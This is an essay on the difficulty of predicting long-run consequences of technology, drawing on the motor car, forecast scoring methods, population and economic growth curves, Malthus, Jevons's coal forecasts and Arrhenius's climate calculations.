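# Predicting the long-run consequences of growing human power

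## What is being predicted, and what counts as getting it right

Long-range technological forecasting tries to predict how new human abilities will change the basic conditions of life over decades or centuries. Forecasters have tried to foresee how many people the Earth would hold, how long they would live, how they would fight and whether they would alter their own biology. These predictions matter because decisions about energy, weapons and medical research depend on a view, often unstated, of where they will lead. In *The Future of Humanity*, Nick Bostrom (2009) calls predictions about technical and social developments notoriously unreliable, but defends the attempt to make them. Some writers expect a transition they call the Singularity, usually linked to machines more intelligent than people, and disagree about whether anyone can predict what comes after it.

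Judging a forecast requires knowing what it predicted. Someone could easily be right in predicting that most households will own a car but wrong in predicting that cities will spread out along motorways.

### Technology and the power it gives

Bostrom uses the word "technology" broadly, to cover techniques, processes and institutions as well as gadgets and machines. His examples include language, tractors, double-entry bookkeeping and Robert's Rules of Order, the American manual for running meetings. All of them involve useful information that people can pass on to one another. Strictly speaking, a tractor is a piece of equipment, and the technology is the knowledge of how to make tractors. The distinction matters for prediction because knowledge has tended to accumulate from one generation to the next, even though equipment wears out. This is why Bostrom thinks technological development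 gives history a direction.

A technological capability is something people can do with technology, whether or not they choose to do it. Some capabilities give people power over their surroundings, such as heating a house with a boiler, and others give them power over themselves, such as staying awake at the wheel by drinking coffee. Coffee has a mild effect, but Bostrom thinks that direct changes to human biology could affect people more profoundly than changes in belief, habit or education, and he mentions drugs that would let users adjust their own personality or moral character. Forecasters who predict how people will respond to a new machine usually assume that the people will stay much as they are, but they can't assume this when the technology changes what people want.

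A long-run consequence is a lasting change in a basic condition of human life. Bostrom's list of such conditions includes population size, life expectancy, material standards of living, the nature of work, war and the state of the natural environment. He avoids calling the growth of capability "progress" because greater capability need not make things better.

### Six links, and a motor car

Between a capability and a lasting consequence lies a chain of events, and a full prediction has to get all of it right. For the motor car the chain runs roughly like this:

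1. A capability becomes possible. Engineers learn to build an engine small and light enough to drive a carriage.
2. Someone develops it. Manufacturers turn the engine and carriage into a product that they can sell.
3. People use it in certain ways. They drive to work every day, when they might have kept the car for Sunday outings.
4. Direct effects follow. Drivers burn petrol, and exhaust gases enter the air.
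5. People and nature respond. Families move away from the railway stations, sunlight turns the exhaust into smog, and legislators restrict what may come out of the exhaust pipe.
6. A lasting condition results. Many cities become spread-out places in which daily life is difficult without a car.

People at the time foresaw some of this, but not all. In 1892 the American Press Association asked 74 prominent men and women to describe life a hundred years on. According to *Don't Blame the Future*, a light-hearted article from the U.S. Department of Transportation, none of them came anywhere near the future of the automobile and the highway. That is a little harsh, since the article also lists a forecast that electric carriages would replace horses. By 1903 the belief that the car would soon supersede the horse was commonplace, according to Flink (2010) in *Car Culture*. In 1900 Albert Pope, then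 the leading American maker of bicycles and cars, had predicted that the automobile would "in time be the universal means of transportation". Pope had a commercial interest in saying so, but his forecast holds up well for American use.

Use is only halfway along the chain. It has direct effects, and people then respond to them. Some of the car's direct effects were easy to foresee. Mack's teaching notes on the history of the automobile list petrol stations and greater petrol production as predictable consequences, and pollution as an unintended one. People's responses were harder to predict. The Wilson Quarterly's *Automobile Age* describes American cities of the early 1900s, where overcrowded trolleys snarled already chaotic traffic and people had great hopes for the car. (One of the forecasters of 1892 had similarly hoped that the trolley would cure urban overcrowding.) According to American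 Heritage's account of Mitchell Gordon's book *Sick Cities*, the urban population then scattered, public transit nearly disappeared and there was a nationwide traffic jam. Gordon was arguing against the car, which may not have caused all this alone. Still, the early hopes were plainly mistaken in leaving out the people who would travel more, or live further out, once travel became easier.

A forecast can also fail at a much earlier step, when a technology works but people don't adopt it. In 1969, Fredric Appel promised readers of *National Geographic* that, within their lifetimes, electric cars would carry them through the city at 90 miles an hour on automated "guideways". General Motors' head of research had told Appel that automated highways were technically feasible, and he seems to have been right. In 1997, specially equipped cars drove themselves along 7.6 miles of motorway near San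 Diego, following magnets in the road surface. But when the U.S. Department of Transportation revisited Appel's article in 2006, the test had led to no automated highway for daily use.

Appel's engineers also expected electric cars to solve the smog problem. The air was much cleaner by 2006, as they had expected, but the improvement came from tighter emissions standards and catalytic converters rather than electric cars. By one calculation from 2003, emissions from road vehicles had fallen 77% since 1970.

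If a forecaster has an 80% chance of getting each of the six links in the chain right, given that she has the earlier ones right, her chance of getting all six is about 26% (0.8⁶). Even at 90% a link, it is only 53%. These are the odds of foreseeing one particular route, so they can understate her chance of predicting an outcome that has several routes leading to it, as in the smog case.

### The traveller

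Bostrom similarly argues that predictability does not have to fall with distance in time. It may be very hard to say where a traveller is an hour after she sets out, but after five hours one can say with confidence that she has arrived. He applies this to the very remote future of humanity, which may be relatively easy to predict because physics and cosmology bear on it directly.

The comparison works because the traveller has a destination and corrects her wrong turns until she gets there. It is less clear whether technology has anything like a destination. Bostrom suggests one when he conjectures that people will eventually attain every important capability that is possible, as long as research continues. Even if he is right, this tells us only the first step in the chain, which is what people will be able to do. He says himself that they may use a capability in ways that are hard to predict,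 or never use it.

His other starting point is that predictability is a matter of degree. He was answering Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz, who had argued in a paper on nanotechnology that preparing for the future does not require accurate prediction. They thought it requires knowledge, a capacity to learn from experience, attention to the present and resilient institutions. Bostrom replies that each of these depends on prediction. Experience helps only if its lessons still apply in the future, and nobody can tell which institutions will prove resilient without some idea of what they will have to withstand. The reply seems correct, but Crow and Sarewitz could accept that planners need modest predictions and still deny that anyone can supply ambitious ones.

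If predictability comes in degrees, it is better to ask what sort of claim someone made and how to check it than to ask whether we can predict the future.

### Kinds of prediction and how to score them

The kind of prediction that is easiest to prove wrong is the dated point forecast, which gives a number or an event and a time. For example, dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst* reports that the United Nations currently expects world population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. People alive then can measure the error in both the number and the date. The size of the errors is worth recording, as well as whether the forecast came true. In 1996 a General Motors manager predicted that by 2012 drivers would tell the car where to go and not touch the wheel until they parked. The forecast failed because no such car was on sale in 2012, but coming true late would be a different kind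 of failure from never coming true.

If a forecaster gives an event an 80% chance and it does not happen, that alone does not prove her wrong. Over many forecasts, though, about 80% of the events to which she gives that chance should happen. The Brier score, a common measure, squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, while a 50% forecast always scores 0.25. Scores are averaged across forecasts, and a lower average is better. This method requires many forecasts whose outcomes are known, and a person who forecasts fifty years ahead will not live to see many of those outcomes.

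A conditional prediction, of the form "if this is done, that will follow", can be tested only if the thing is done. Climate scientists use separate terms for projections and predictions. In the World Bank's glossary, a projection depends on assumptions about, for example, future economic and technological developments, which may or may not come true, and it becomes a prediction only when someone labels it "most likely". A fair scorer therefore checks whether the assumptions held before checking the result. Suppose someone warned in 1969 that smog would thicken if traffic doubled and exhausts stayed as they were. Exhausts changed, so the cleaner air of later decades counts neither for nor against her, and we can only examine her reasoning.

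One can also predict only the direction of a change. Bostrom's examples are that computers will become faster, materials stronger and medicine able to cure more diseases. Scoring such a prediction requires only the sign of the change, so it is easy to get right. Flipping a coin would get half of them right, and expecting every trend to continue will often do better. Correct directional predictions deserve credit mainly when they go against the trend or what others believed.

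Finally, a forecaster may rule something out. Bostrom counts even this as a degree of predictability. Our World in Data's *How has world population growth changed over time?* (2023) reports that in the United Nations' main projection of the time, the world does not reach 11 billion people this century. Reaching that number would refute the forecast immediately, but the forecast can't be confirmed until the century ends. Such a forecast is more useful the more seriously people took the outcome it excludes, so ruling out a population of a trillion by 2100 would be safe but useless.

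None of these tests works on a forecast that is too vague to check. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019), a review for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, found that this fault was common in past long-range forecasts. One from 1964 predicted "reliable" weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988 without saying how accurate "reliable" was. Some vague forecasts can still be judged, because every reasonable reading of them turns out true or every one turns out false, but many cannot. The blogger niplav, who set out to measure accuracy over shorter spans, quotes more of Muehlhauser's complaints: forecasters rarely put a number on their confidence, and there is usually no simple baseline method to compare their forecasts with. Without a baseline, a good score may only mean that the questions were easy.

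### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Many long-run forecasts extend a curve, often an exponential one. Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, though people often use "exponential" to mean "fast". The Union of Concerned Scientists points out in *The World's Population Hasn't Grown Exponentially for at Least Half a Century* that a population growing at a steady 0.01% a year is also growing exponentially. A constant growth rate gives a constant doubling time of roughly 70 divided by the percentage, which is about 35 years at 2% and about 7,000 years at 0.01%. A quantity that grows exponentially can become enormous, but it remains finite at every date.

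In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises with size. In the simplest case, doubling the population doubles its percentage growth rate. If the first doubling takes 100 years, the next takes 50, then 25, then 12.5. The total never passes 200 years, so the formula gives infinitely many doublings within two centuries. The population at time *t* is *C* / (*T* − *t*), where *C* is a constant and *T* is the date at which the divisor reaches zero and the formula gives infinity. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity. No real population can reach it, so the formula must stop describing the world before *T*.

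The history of world population shows why forecasters have found both curves tempting.

| World population | Period | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.5 billion | early 9th to mid-16th century | nearly 700 |
| 0.5 to 1 billion | mid-16th century to 1805 | about 250 |
| 1 to 2 billion | 1805 to about 1925 | about 120 |
| 2 to 4 billion | about 1925 to 1974 | about 49 |
| 4 to 8 billion | 1974 to 2022 | about 48 |
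| 5 to 10 billion | 1987 to about 2059 (projection) | more than 70 |

The historical rows are calculated from dates in Our World in Data, except the date for 8 billion, which comes from the United Nations' *A century of world population trends*, as does the projection. If growth were exponential, every number in the last column would be the same. Until 1974 the numbers fall by half or more at each step, roughly as they would if growth were hyperbolic. If that pattern had continued, the next doubling would have taken about 25 years, but it took 48. The annual growth rate peaked at a little over 2% in the early 1960s and has declined since. Downey, in *The World Population Singularity*, thinks it unlikely that world population will ever double again.

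World economic output has not slowed as much. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, notes that it doubled between 2000 and 2019, and that over the long run the economy has on average doubled faster the bigger it has become. He finds that a hyperbolic-type curve fits the estimates since 10,000 BCE remarkably well. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, reads much the same history as a few long periods of steady exponential growth, with jumps to faster rates between them. Output doubled about every 230,000 years among hunters, every 860 years among farmers and every 15 years under modern industry. His sum of four exponentials misses the data by 1.8% on average, against 10% for the best simple hyperbola, although it also has more parameters to adjust. The two kinds of curve look similar over a long enough span, but they lead to different forecasts.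 On Hanson's reading, growth can continue at its present rate until a new mode replaces it, whereas on a hyperbola it has to keep speeding up.

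## Farming and industry: two transformations that contemporaries did not foresee

The shifts from hunting to farming and from farming to industry are two of the jumps in Hanson's history of growth. We have no forecast to check for farming, because people in the Fertile Crescent of the Middle East took it up about 10,000 years ago, some 5,000 years before anyone could write a prediction down. We can only ask what a forecaster would have had to get right, and whether she had any chance of doing so. We have better evidence for industry, because two well-informed Britons, Thomas Robert Malthus in 1798 and William Stanley Jevons in 1865, published detailed arguments about where growth was heading.

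### What farming did to the farmers

Skeletons suggest that most early farmers did not eat better than foragers, at least for the first few thousand years, although a forecaster might reasonably have expected them to. Children who are often hungry or ill tend to become shorter adults, so archaeologists use height as a rough measure of health in early life. *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2016) compared 407 adult skeletons of foragers and farmers from Central and Southeast Europe and found impaired growth among the early farmers, followed by about 6,000 years of gradual recovery. *Ancient origins of low lean mass among South Asians* gives an estimate that men in South Asia became about 9 cm shorter after food production began. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* reports that a systematic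 review found falling height in 14 separate analyses, which together cover Europe, Africa, the Middle East, Asia and the Americas.

*Evolution of Lactase Persistence* reports that researchers in the 1980s found more bone disease alongside the shorter stature among early farmers, and that later work has largely confirmed the fall in height. *The Elevated Susceptibility to Diabetes in India* describes enamel defects, which form when a child's growth is interrupted, in Indian teeth from the period when farming emerged. The usual explanation is that early farmers got a narrower range of nutrients than foragers, ran a greater risk of famine, and stayed in one place, where infections spread more easily.

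Archaeologists still dispute how much of this to blame on farming. In some places height rose slightly before it fell, and in others it held steady or increased. A bigger problem is that in many regions bodies were already getting smaller before anyone there farmed, according to *Dairying and the evolution and consequences of lactase persistence in humans*. The central Mediterranean has an unusually long record, with 383 people spread over 30,000 years. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* reports that height there was falling before farming, fell faster from about 9,000 years ago and reached its lowest point about 6,500 years ago. Farming seems to have worsened a decline that had begun for other reasons.

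Short skeletons may also be weaker evidence against farming than they seem. The Mediterranean researchers suggest that farmers' bodies may have diverted energy from growth into fighting infection or having more children. Bone lesions also take time to form, so a cemetery with few lesions may hold people who died quickly. Farmers' leg bones grew weaker too, which archaeologists traditionally attribute to a less active life. *Contemporary small-scale subsistence populations offer unique insights into human musculoskeletal health* presents evidence from living populations that makes this explanation doubtful, since farmers can be more active than foragers and farmers' children generally start work earlier.

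Whatever their health, farmers soon became much more numerous. Settled women had children at shorter intervals, and Bostrom puts the human population at about 5 million when farming began and about 200 million by the year 1. Grain can be stored, so families could own it and pass it on, and rulers could tax it. Some farming villages in the Indus valley grew into cities. States with tax collectors and armies appeared in Mesopotamia and Egypt a little over 5,000 years ago, about 5,000 years after farming began.

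### Why no early farmer could have seen it

The change was far too slow to notice. Growth from 5 million people to 200 million over 8,000 years is about 0.05% a year. A village of 200 people growing at that rate would gain about three people in thirty years, and one bad winter could reverse that gain. If men lost 9 cm in height over 2,500 years, each generation was about a millimetre shorter than the one before.

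Detecting trends like these requires comparing dates centuries apart. Early farmers kept no records that allowed this, and as Bostrom points out, the excavations and carbon dating that now fill the gap are recent. Even a woman who noticed that her district had grown more crowded since her great-grandmother's day would have had to decide whether the growth would continue or reverse, and the idea that history runs in cycles once seemed natural.

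The economist Robert Heilbroner argued in *Visions of the Future* (1996) that people have held only three broad views of the future. Through all of prehistory and most of history, they expected the material conditions of life to stay the same. Rulers in the first stratified societies dreamt of triumph or ruin, but Heilbroner found no mention in their papyri and cuneiform tablets of any change in how people lived. From the eighteenth century, people in industrialising countries came to expect a better future. According to the bookseller Tertulia's description of the book, Heilbroner attributed this to science, capitalism and the idea that people were masters of their own destinies. Since about 1950, people have expected technology to bring danger as well as benefits.

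A scheme this broad must have exceptions, and reviews of the book differ on when the first phase ended. Publishers Weekly's *Visions of the Future* puts it around 1700, and Times Higher Education's *Peeping over the parapets* puts it around 1750. But the scheme does fit the farmers. For most of that time, expecting no change was also a good way to forecast. A Sumerian who predicted that her grandchildren would plough, eat and die much as she did would have been right, and so would nearly everyone who repeated her prediction over the next four thousand years. Nobody could have told from this record of success that the prediction would eventually fail.

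### Malthus and the two ratios

By the 1790s some educated people expected great improvement. One was William Godwin, an English radical who thought that reason could free society from poverty and oppression. Malthus, a clergyman, explains in the preface to the *First Essay on Population* that he began writing after discussing one of Godwin's essays with a friend. He wanted to show that the improvement Godwin hoped for was impossible.

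Malthus, in *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), assumes that people need food and that the passion between the sexes will stay roughly as strong as it is. From the second assumption he infers that population grows geometrically (that is, exponentially) when nothing checks it. His evidence comes from the United States, where land was plentiful and where he reckoned that the population had doubled in 25 years. Food, he argues, can at best grow arithmetically, by the same amount in each 25 years. He does not derive this limit from a law of nature. He thinks it contrary to everything known about land that British farms could keep doubling their output, and he regards even equal additions as generous.

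Under these two ratios, if population and food both start at 1, then after 225 years population reaches 512 and food reaches 10. People need food, so something must hold their numbers down. Some put off marriage because they foresee that they could not support a family. Others marry, and hunger or disease kills their children. Malthus also describes a cycle that works through wages. When population grows faster than food, labour becomes cheap and food expensive, so fewer people marry. Cheap labour encourages farmers to cultivate new land, food becomes easier to get, and population rises again. He thought historians had missed this cycle because they wrote only about the upper classes.

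Malthus concluded that no reform could permanently lift the mass of people out of want. He thought population had pressed on the food supply throughout history and predicted that it would continue to do so, though many people remember his argument as a forecast of famine at some future date.

Malthus's argument fits the past well. Archaeologists later found that early farming was close to what it implies. More food led to more people, but their height suggests they were no better fed. England's population also grew slowly in the period just before his own. It was 6.12 million in 1701 and 6.15 million in 1741, including Wales, according to a table from Jevons's book reproduced in *Quotes, data and comments*.

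The pattern broke down within his lifetime. The population of England and Wales grew by 18% between 1811 and 1821. By the 1860s Britain's population had about doubled since the start of the century, and its coal use per head had quadrupled. Jevons wrote that the repeal of the Corn Laws, which had restricted grain imports, had thrown the country "from corn upon coal". Britain could now sell manufactures and buy food from abroad, so its population was no longer limited by what British farms could produce.

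Imports can't explain how the world as a whole fed its growing population. Malthus took a world population of one billion as his example, which is about what it was in 1805, and projected 225 years ahead, to 2023. By then, his ratios allow food for 10 billion people and, without checks, a population of 512 billion. The actual population was about 8 billion, so world food production grew roughly as much as he had supposed it could at most. His larger error was about family size, since people had far fewer children than they could have fed. He knew that couples might delay marriage, but he did not expect small families to become normal in rich countries while food was plentiful.

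Malthus had limited evidence in 1798. He put Britain's population at about 7 million, but the country's first census, three years later, counted over 10 million. Hardly any country had yet shown that birth rates could fall as people grew richer. The population historian E. A. Wrigley defended Malthus as an accurate observer of what Wrigley called an organic economy, in which the land had to supply fuel, fodder and raw materials as well as food. On this view, Malthus understood the old economy just as coal was releasing Britain from it. This seems a fair defence of his economics, but it doesn't excuse his confidence that the old pattern would last. When he rewrote the *Essay* under his own name, he gave more weight to people who chose to marry late. He had already described such people in 1798, so he could have allowed then that restraint might spread.

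### Jevons and the coal table

Coal was the obvious candidate for the next limit. When members of the House of Commons began asking in the 1860s whether Britain might run short of it, nobody had extensively studied reserves and industrial use, according to *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question* (2014). Jevons, an economist in his late twenties, wrote *The Coal Question* in the summer of 1864.

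Jevons had very little data for *The Coal Question*. Officials had counted the coal raised from British mines only since 1854. Guesses published between 1848 and 1854 had ranged from 31.5 to 56.6 million tons a year, and the first count came to 64.7 million. From ten years of these returns, Jevons calculated an average growth rate of 3.26% a year. Because trade fluctuated, he also compared two busy years, 1854 and 1861, which gave 3.7%. He settled on 3.5% and projected it forward for a century.

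| | Million tons |
|---|---|
| Coal raised in 1861, Jevons's starting point | 83.6 |
| Coal in 1961 if growth continued at 3.5% a year | 2,607.5 |
| Coal actually used in the United Kingdom in 1961 | 190.0 |
| All fuels used in 1961, as the equivalent weight of coal | 264.3 |

The table gave almost fourteen times the coal that Britain used. The figures for actual use come from Hansard (1962), the record of Parliament. They leave out exports, which Jevons's series includes, but the gap is too wide for this to matter much.

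Jevons used these figures to show that growth at 3.5% could not last, not to forecast consumption. The whole series to 1970 added up to about 100 billion tons, but the geologist Edward Hull had estimated that Britain had 83 billion within 4,000 feet of the surface. According to The Victorian Web, the caption on Jevons's graph of the same numbers calls them a "supposed future consumption" that shows an impossibility. He expected miners to have to dig deeper, rather than the mines to run out suddenly, and he reckoned that coal from an average depth of 2,000 feet would cost manufacturers twice as much. He expected expensive coal to damage British industry and its lead over other countries within a century at most, and perhaps within a lifetime.

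The book was a success. Monthly Review's *Capitalism and the Curse of Energy Efficiency* reports that John Stuart Mill praised it in the Commons in April 1866. But A. W. Flux, who edited the 1906 edition of Jevons, complained that two Royal Commissions had read the table as a prophecy and then dismissed Jevons because it had not come true.

Flux was right to defend him on this point. The closest the book comes to a forecast of coal output is a remark that consumption would probably reach three or four times its level at the time within half a century. British production peaked in 1913 at 292 million tonnes, a little over three times the output of 1864 (Our World in Data, 2019). Probably few other forecasts from the period were more accurate over fifty years.

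Jevons also foresaw that Britain would lose its lead. By 1899 it had fallen to second place among the world's coal producers, behind the United States, and Flux expected Germany to overtake it within about two decades. *Jevons' coal question* (Resilience, 2011) goes further than Flux, arguing that Jevons correctly foresaw the fate of British coal, although the peak did less harm than he had feared.

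### Saving coal and using more of it

Jevons argued that better engines would make the coal run out faster, though many of his contemporaries thought they would make it last. He reasoned that an industry's coal use is the number of works multiplied by the coal each one burns. If a blast furnace needs less coal for each ton of iron, profits rise and investors build more furnaces. Iron becomes cheaper, people buy more of it, and in time the extra furnaces burn more coal than the improvement saved. Cheap iron also helps other industries that burn coal. Economists now call this the Jevons effect or the Jevons paradox.

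Jevons's main example was the steam engine. Thomas Savery's early engine wasted so much heat that few people could afford to run one. Jevons wrote that "it consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high". Between 1769 and 1859, the work that engines got from a bushel of coal rose about tenfold, and steam power spread through British industry. In the Scottish iron trade, the coal needed for each ton of iron fell by more than two-thirds, while total coal consumption rose tenfold.

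The Scottish figures show that the argument depends on a large increase in demand. If the coal needed per ton of iron falls to a third, total coal use rises only if output more than triples. For coal use to rise tenfold, output had to grow about thirtyfold. Scottish ironmasters were selling to railway builders at the time, so efficiency explains only part of that growth. The effect is strongest where a cheaper product opens up new uses, and weaker where people soon have as much as they want. Jevons knew this. Homes burned about a third of British coal, and he thought that any coal households gave up would mostly stay in the ground for later generations. His claim was about manufacturing in a period of rapid growth, and he had good evidence for it there.

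### Why the check never came as he expected

Jevons devoted a chapter to possible substitutes for coal and rejected them all. Windmills and water wheels were already close to their maximum efficiency, while steam engines could still improve at least threefold. Tidal basins would silt up. Someone had suggested using wind-generated electricity to make hydrogen, but hydrogen was too bulky and leaked through ordinary pipes. Petroleum was better than coal for many purposes, but he thought its supply "far more limited and uncertain" and its price too high. He concluded that it was unreasonable to expect anything better ever to replace coal.

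This was his clearest mistake. The UK government's *Solid Fuels and Derived Gases* (2025) records that Britain's last coal-fired power station closed on 30 September 2024, by which time gas, nuclear power and renewables had replaced coal. British mines produced 120,000 tonnes in 2025, according to the UK government's *DUKES 2026 Chapter 2* (2026), though they had not run out of coal. Even if Britain had mined coal at its record 1913 rate every year since 1861, it would have extracted about 48 billion tonnes, a little over half of Hull's estimate. Much of the rest lay too deep or in seams too thin to be worth mining once other fuels were cheap. Jevons was therefore right that cost would matter more than the amount in the ground, though he wrongly thought Britain would have to pay that cost.

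The gap in the 1961 figures comes mostly from slower growth in the demand for energy, rather than from the use of oil. British fuel use grew by a little over 1% a year between 1861 and 1961. Oil, hydroelectricity, nuclear power and gas together supplied the equivalent of only 74 million tons of coal in 1961. If Britain had burned coal instead, it would still have used only about a tenth of the amount in Jevons's table.

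The slowdown began early. Comparing ten-year averages, Flux found that output grew by 3.9% a year up to the decade ending in 1874, by 2.6% over the next ten years and by about 2% after that. He suggested that coal use had grown unusually fast while steam engines were replacing older sources of power, and that it did not need to grow as fast to keep a steam-driven economy going. He argued that the slowdown therefore need not mean Britain was doing badly.

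That explanation supports Jevons less than Flux seems to have thought. If growth slowed because most factories already had their engines, then expensive coal did not slow it. Flux also pointed out that growth at 2% would lead to impossible totals too, only later. The same is true of any steady growth rate, so Jevons was bound to be right that the growth would end. But his reasoning failed on what mattered for Britain, which was why the growth ended and whether people became poorer as a result. Britain became much richer even though it lost its industrial lead.

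### The evidence Jevons had

Some signs of slower growth were in his own book. He noted that the population of England and Wales grew by 18% between 1811 and 1821 but by only 12% between 1851 and 1861. He used these figures to explain the difference between absolute and relative growth, then argued that children who live as their parents did will multiply at the same rate. The tonnage of British steamships grew by 256% in the 1820s, 156% in the 1830s and 95% in the 1840s, as one would expect of a new machine. But steamship growth picked up again in the 1850s, and both imports and shipping as a whole were growing faster than ever. An impartial reader in 1865 could have doubted that 3.5% growth would last, even without a coal shortage, but could hardly have said when it would slow.

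Jevons is harder to fault over oil, because commercial drilling in the United States had begun only six years earlier and nobody knew how much oil there was. The philosopher Karl Popper later argued that no one can predict today what people will only discover tomorrow. Yet Dionysius Lardner, a contemporary of Jevons who wrote popular science, had predicted that "other and more powerful mechanical agents" would replace coal long before the mines were empty. He put his hopes in electricity, magnetism and the decomposition of water, and Jevons was right that none of these was a source of energy in itself. Lardner understood the physics less well than Jevons but made a better forecast, because he relied mainly on the general pace of discovery and did not need to know which discovery would matter.

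Jevons might have left more room for that possibility. He accepted that people might someday collect the sun's rays or find some unknown source of power, but he thought this would only destroy Britain's industrial supremacy.

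## Carbon dioxide and warming: a consequence predicted from physics

Burning coal adds carbon dioxide to the air, which warms the Earth no matter how much coal is left. The Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius calculated the size of this effect in 1896. His physics has held up much better than his guess about how much fuel people would burn, and later forecasters have also had trouble predicting fuel use.

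### Arrhenius and the heat of the moon

Air lets most sunlight through to the ground, which warms and gives off infrared radiation. Some gases in the air absorb part of this radiation, and the warmed air sends some of the heat back down. *The Carbon Dioxide Greenhouse Effect* (2026), a history from the American Institute of Physics, describes how John Tyndall identified several of these gases in 1859. Water vapour was the most important, but carbon dioxide also had a strong effect for a gas that makes up only a few parts in ten thousand of the air.

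Arrhenius wanted to explain the ice ages. He did not have the expensive apparatus needed to measure how carbon dioxide and water vapour absorb the Earth's heat, so in *On the Influence of Carbonic Acid in the Air upon the Temperature* he used the American astronomer Samuel Langley's measurements of heat from the moon. When the moon is low, its rays pass through more air, and so through more carbon dioxide. The amount of water vapour in their path also depends on the humidity that night. By comparing Langley's observations, Arrhenius could estimate how much heat each gas absorbed.

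He then calculated the temperature at which the Earth loses as much heat as it gains, for every ten degrees of latitude and every season. More carbon dioxide makes the ground warmer. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, so he raised the water vapour to match and repeated the calculation until the result stopped changing. He assumed that winds, ocean currents and cloud cover stayed the same.

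Arrhenius calculated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the area just north of the equator by 4.95 °C and the area between 60 and 70 degrees north by 6.05 °C. He also found that each time carbon dioxide is multiplied by the same factor, the temperature rises by the same amount. Increasing carbon dioxide by half gives about 3.4 °C of warming, and increasing it by half again, to 2.25 times the original amount, gives about another 3.4 °C.

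Scientists now call the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide "climate sensitivity". In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, gave a best estimate of 3 °C and a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C. Arrhenius, working by hand from observations of the moon, had calculated 5 to 6 °C, nearly twice the modern best estimate. He suspected that his numbers for high concentrations were somewhat too large, and by 1908 he had lowered his estimate to 4 °C, the top of the IPCC's likely range.

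### Three thousand years

Arrhenius's colleague Arvid Högbom had estimated that a year's coal burning increased the carbon dioxide in the air by about a thousandth. In the 1896 paper, Arrhenius did not explicitly say that burning fossil fuels would warm the Earth, and he quoted Högbom's view that industry's contribution was temporary. But according to AIP, he did estimate that carbon dioxide would take perhaps three thousand years to double at the 1896 rate of burning.

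The weak point in Arrhenius's estimate was its constant rate of burning. If burning had grown by 3.5% a year, the rate Jevons used for British coal, people would have burned as much fuel in about 135 years, by the early 2030s, as they would in three thousand years at the constant rate. Actual growth was slower, and AIP thinks a doubling of carbon dioxide is possible as soon as the late twenty-first century. Jevons's growth rate gave absurd figures for British coal, but it would have given Arrhenius a far better estimate than assuming no growth. By 1908 Arrhenius had noticed that coal use was rising quickly, and he suggested that warming might appear within a few centuries.

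Arrhenius also misjudged how quickly the sea would absorb carbon dioxide. He and Högbom thought it would take up five-sixths of the added gas. That is roughly true over many thousands of years, but when people burn fuel quickly, they emit the gas faster than the sea can absorb it. Oceans and land together have taken up only about 55% of emissions.

Arrhenius welcomed warming. NASA Earth Observatory quotes his hope for "more equable" climates, and he expected better plant growth and more food for a larger population. In Sweden, a few degrees of warming did not sound bad. His optimism is easier to understand because he expected the change to take many centuries, and farmers and cities can adapt to slow warming more easily than to warming within a lifetime. Others imagined changing the climate deliberately. The chemist Walther Nernst suggested burning useless coal seams to warm the planet, and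 the mathematician John von Neumann later expected people to control the climate.

### Why the idea lay unused

Most scientists soon rejected Arrhenius's theory. In 1900 Knut Ångström reported an experiment in which his assistant passed infrared radiation through a tube of carbon dioxide. When the assistant removed a third of the gas, the absorption hardly changed. Ångström concluded that carbon dioxide already absorbed all the radiation it could, so adding more would make no difference. Water vapour also seemed to absorb the same wavelengths.

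The experiment treated the atmosphere as a single slab, but the Earth loses heat to space from the thin, dry upper air. Adding carbon dioxide there makes it harder for heat to escape, even if the lower air is already opaque. Arrhenius made a similar argument in reply, but few scientists seem to have noticed or understood it. As late as 1951, a standard American handbook of meteorology described the theory as abandoned.

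In 1938, Guy Callendar, an English steam engineer who studied weather in his spare time, tried to revive the theory that rising carbon dioxide would warm the Earth. He collected old measurements and argued that carbon dioxide had risen by about 10% in a century and had warmed the Earth. He estimated that doubling it would cause 2 °C of warming. His critics doubted the old measurements and pointed out that he had ignored the heat that rising air carries upward. AIP thinks they were reasoning well enough, since later work attributed most of the warming before 1940 to natural causes. An observer in 1938 would have had trouble telling that Callendar was right about the future. In the early 1960s, Charles Keeling's measurements showed conclusively that carbon dioxide was rising fast.

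By then computers could handle the physics that Arrhenius and Callendar had left out. In 1967 Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald modelled the atmosphere as a single column of air in layers, with radiation passing between the layers and convection carrying heat upward. Like Arrhenius, they let water vapour increase as the air warmed. They found that doubling carbon dioxide would cause about 2 °C of warming. Forecasters in the early 1970s took the warming per doubling from such models, guessed how carbon dioxide would rise, and calculated the temperature for each future year. In the late 1980s forecasters began to use more elaborate models, which divide the whole atmosphere into a grid and simulate its circulation.

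### Testing the old projections

Enough time has passed to check these forecasts. In 2020, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues tested 17 of them in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, 14 from eleven papers published between 1970 and 1993 and three from the first three IPCC reports. They compared each projection with the temperatures measured after its publication, up to 2017 at the latest. They counted a projection as consistent with observations if, given the uncertainty, the projected and measured temperature trends could have been the same.

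Ten of the 17 passed. Four of the others gave too much warming and three gave too little.

A forecast of this kind can fail because the model responds wrongly to carbon dioxide or because the forecaster guessed wrongly how much there would be. To separate the two, Hausfather and colleagues also compared the warming with the forcing, which is the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other pollution. It comes in watts per square metre, and doubled carbon dioxide produces about 3.7 of them. Their measure was

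warming per doubling = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing).

If the temperature rises by 0.5 °C while forcing rises by 1 watt per square metre, the implied warming by the time carbon dioxide doubles is 1.85 °C, because a doubling adds about 3.7 watts per square metre. This is lower than the climate sensitivity, which is the warming once the climate has fully adjusted, because the oceans warm slowly. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

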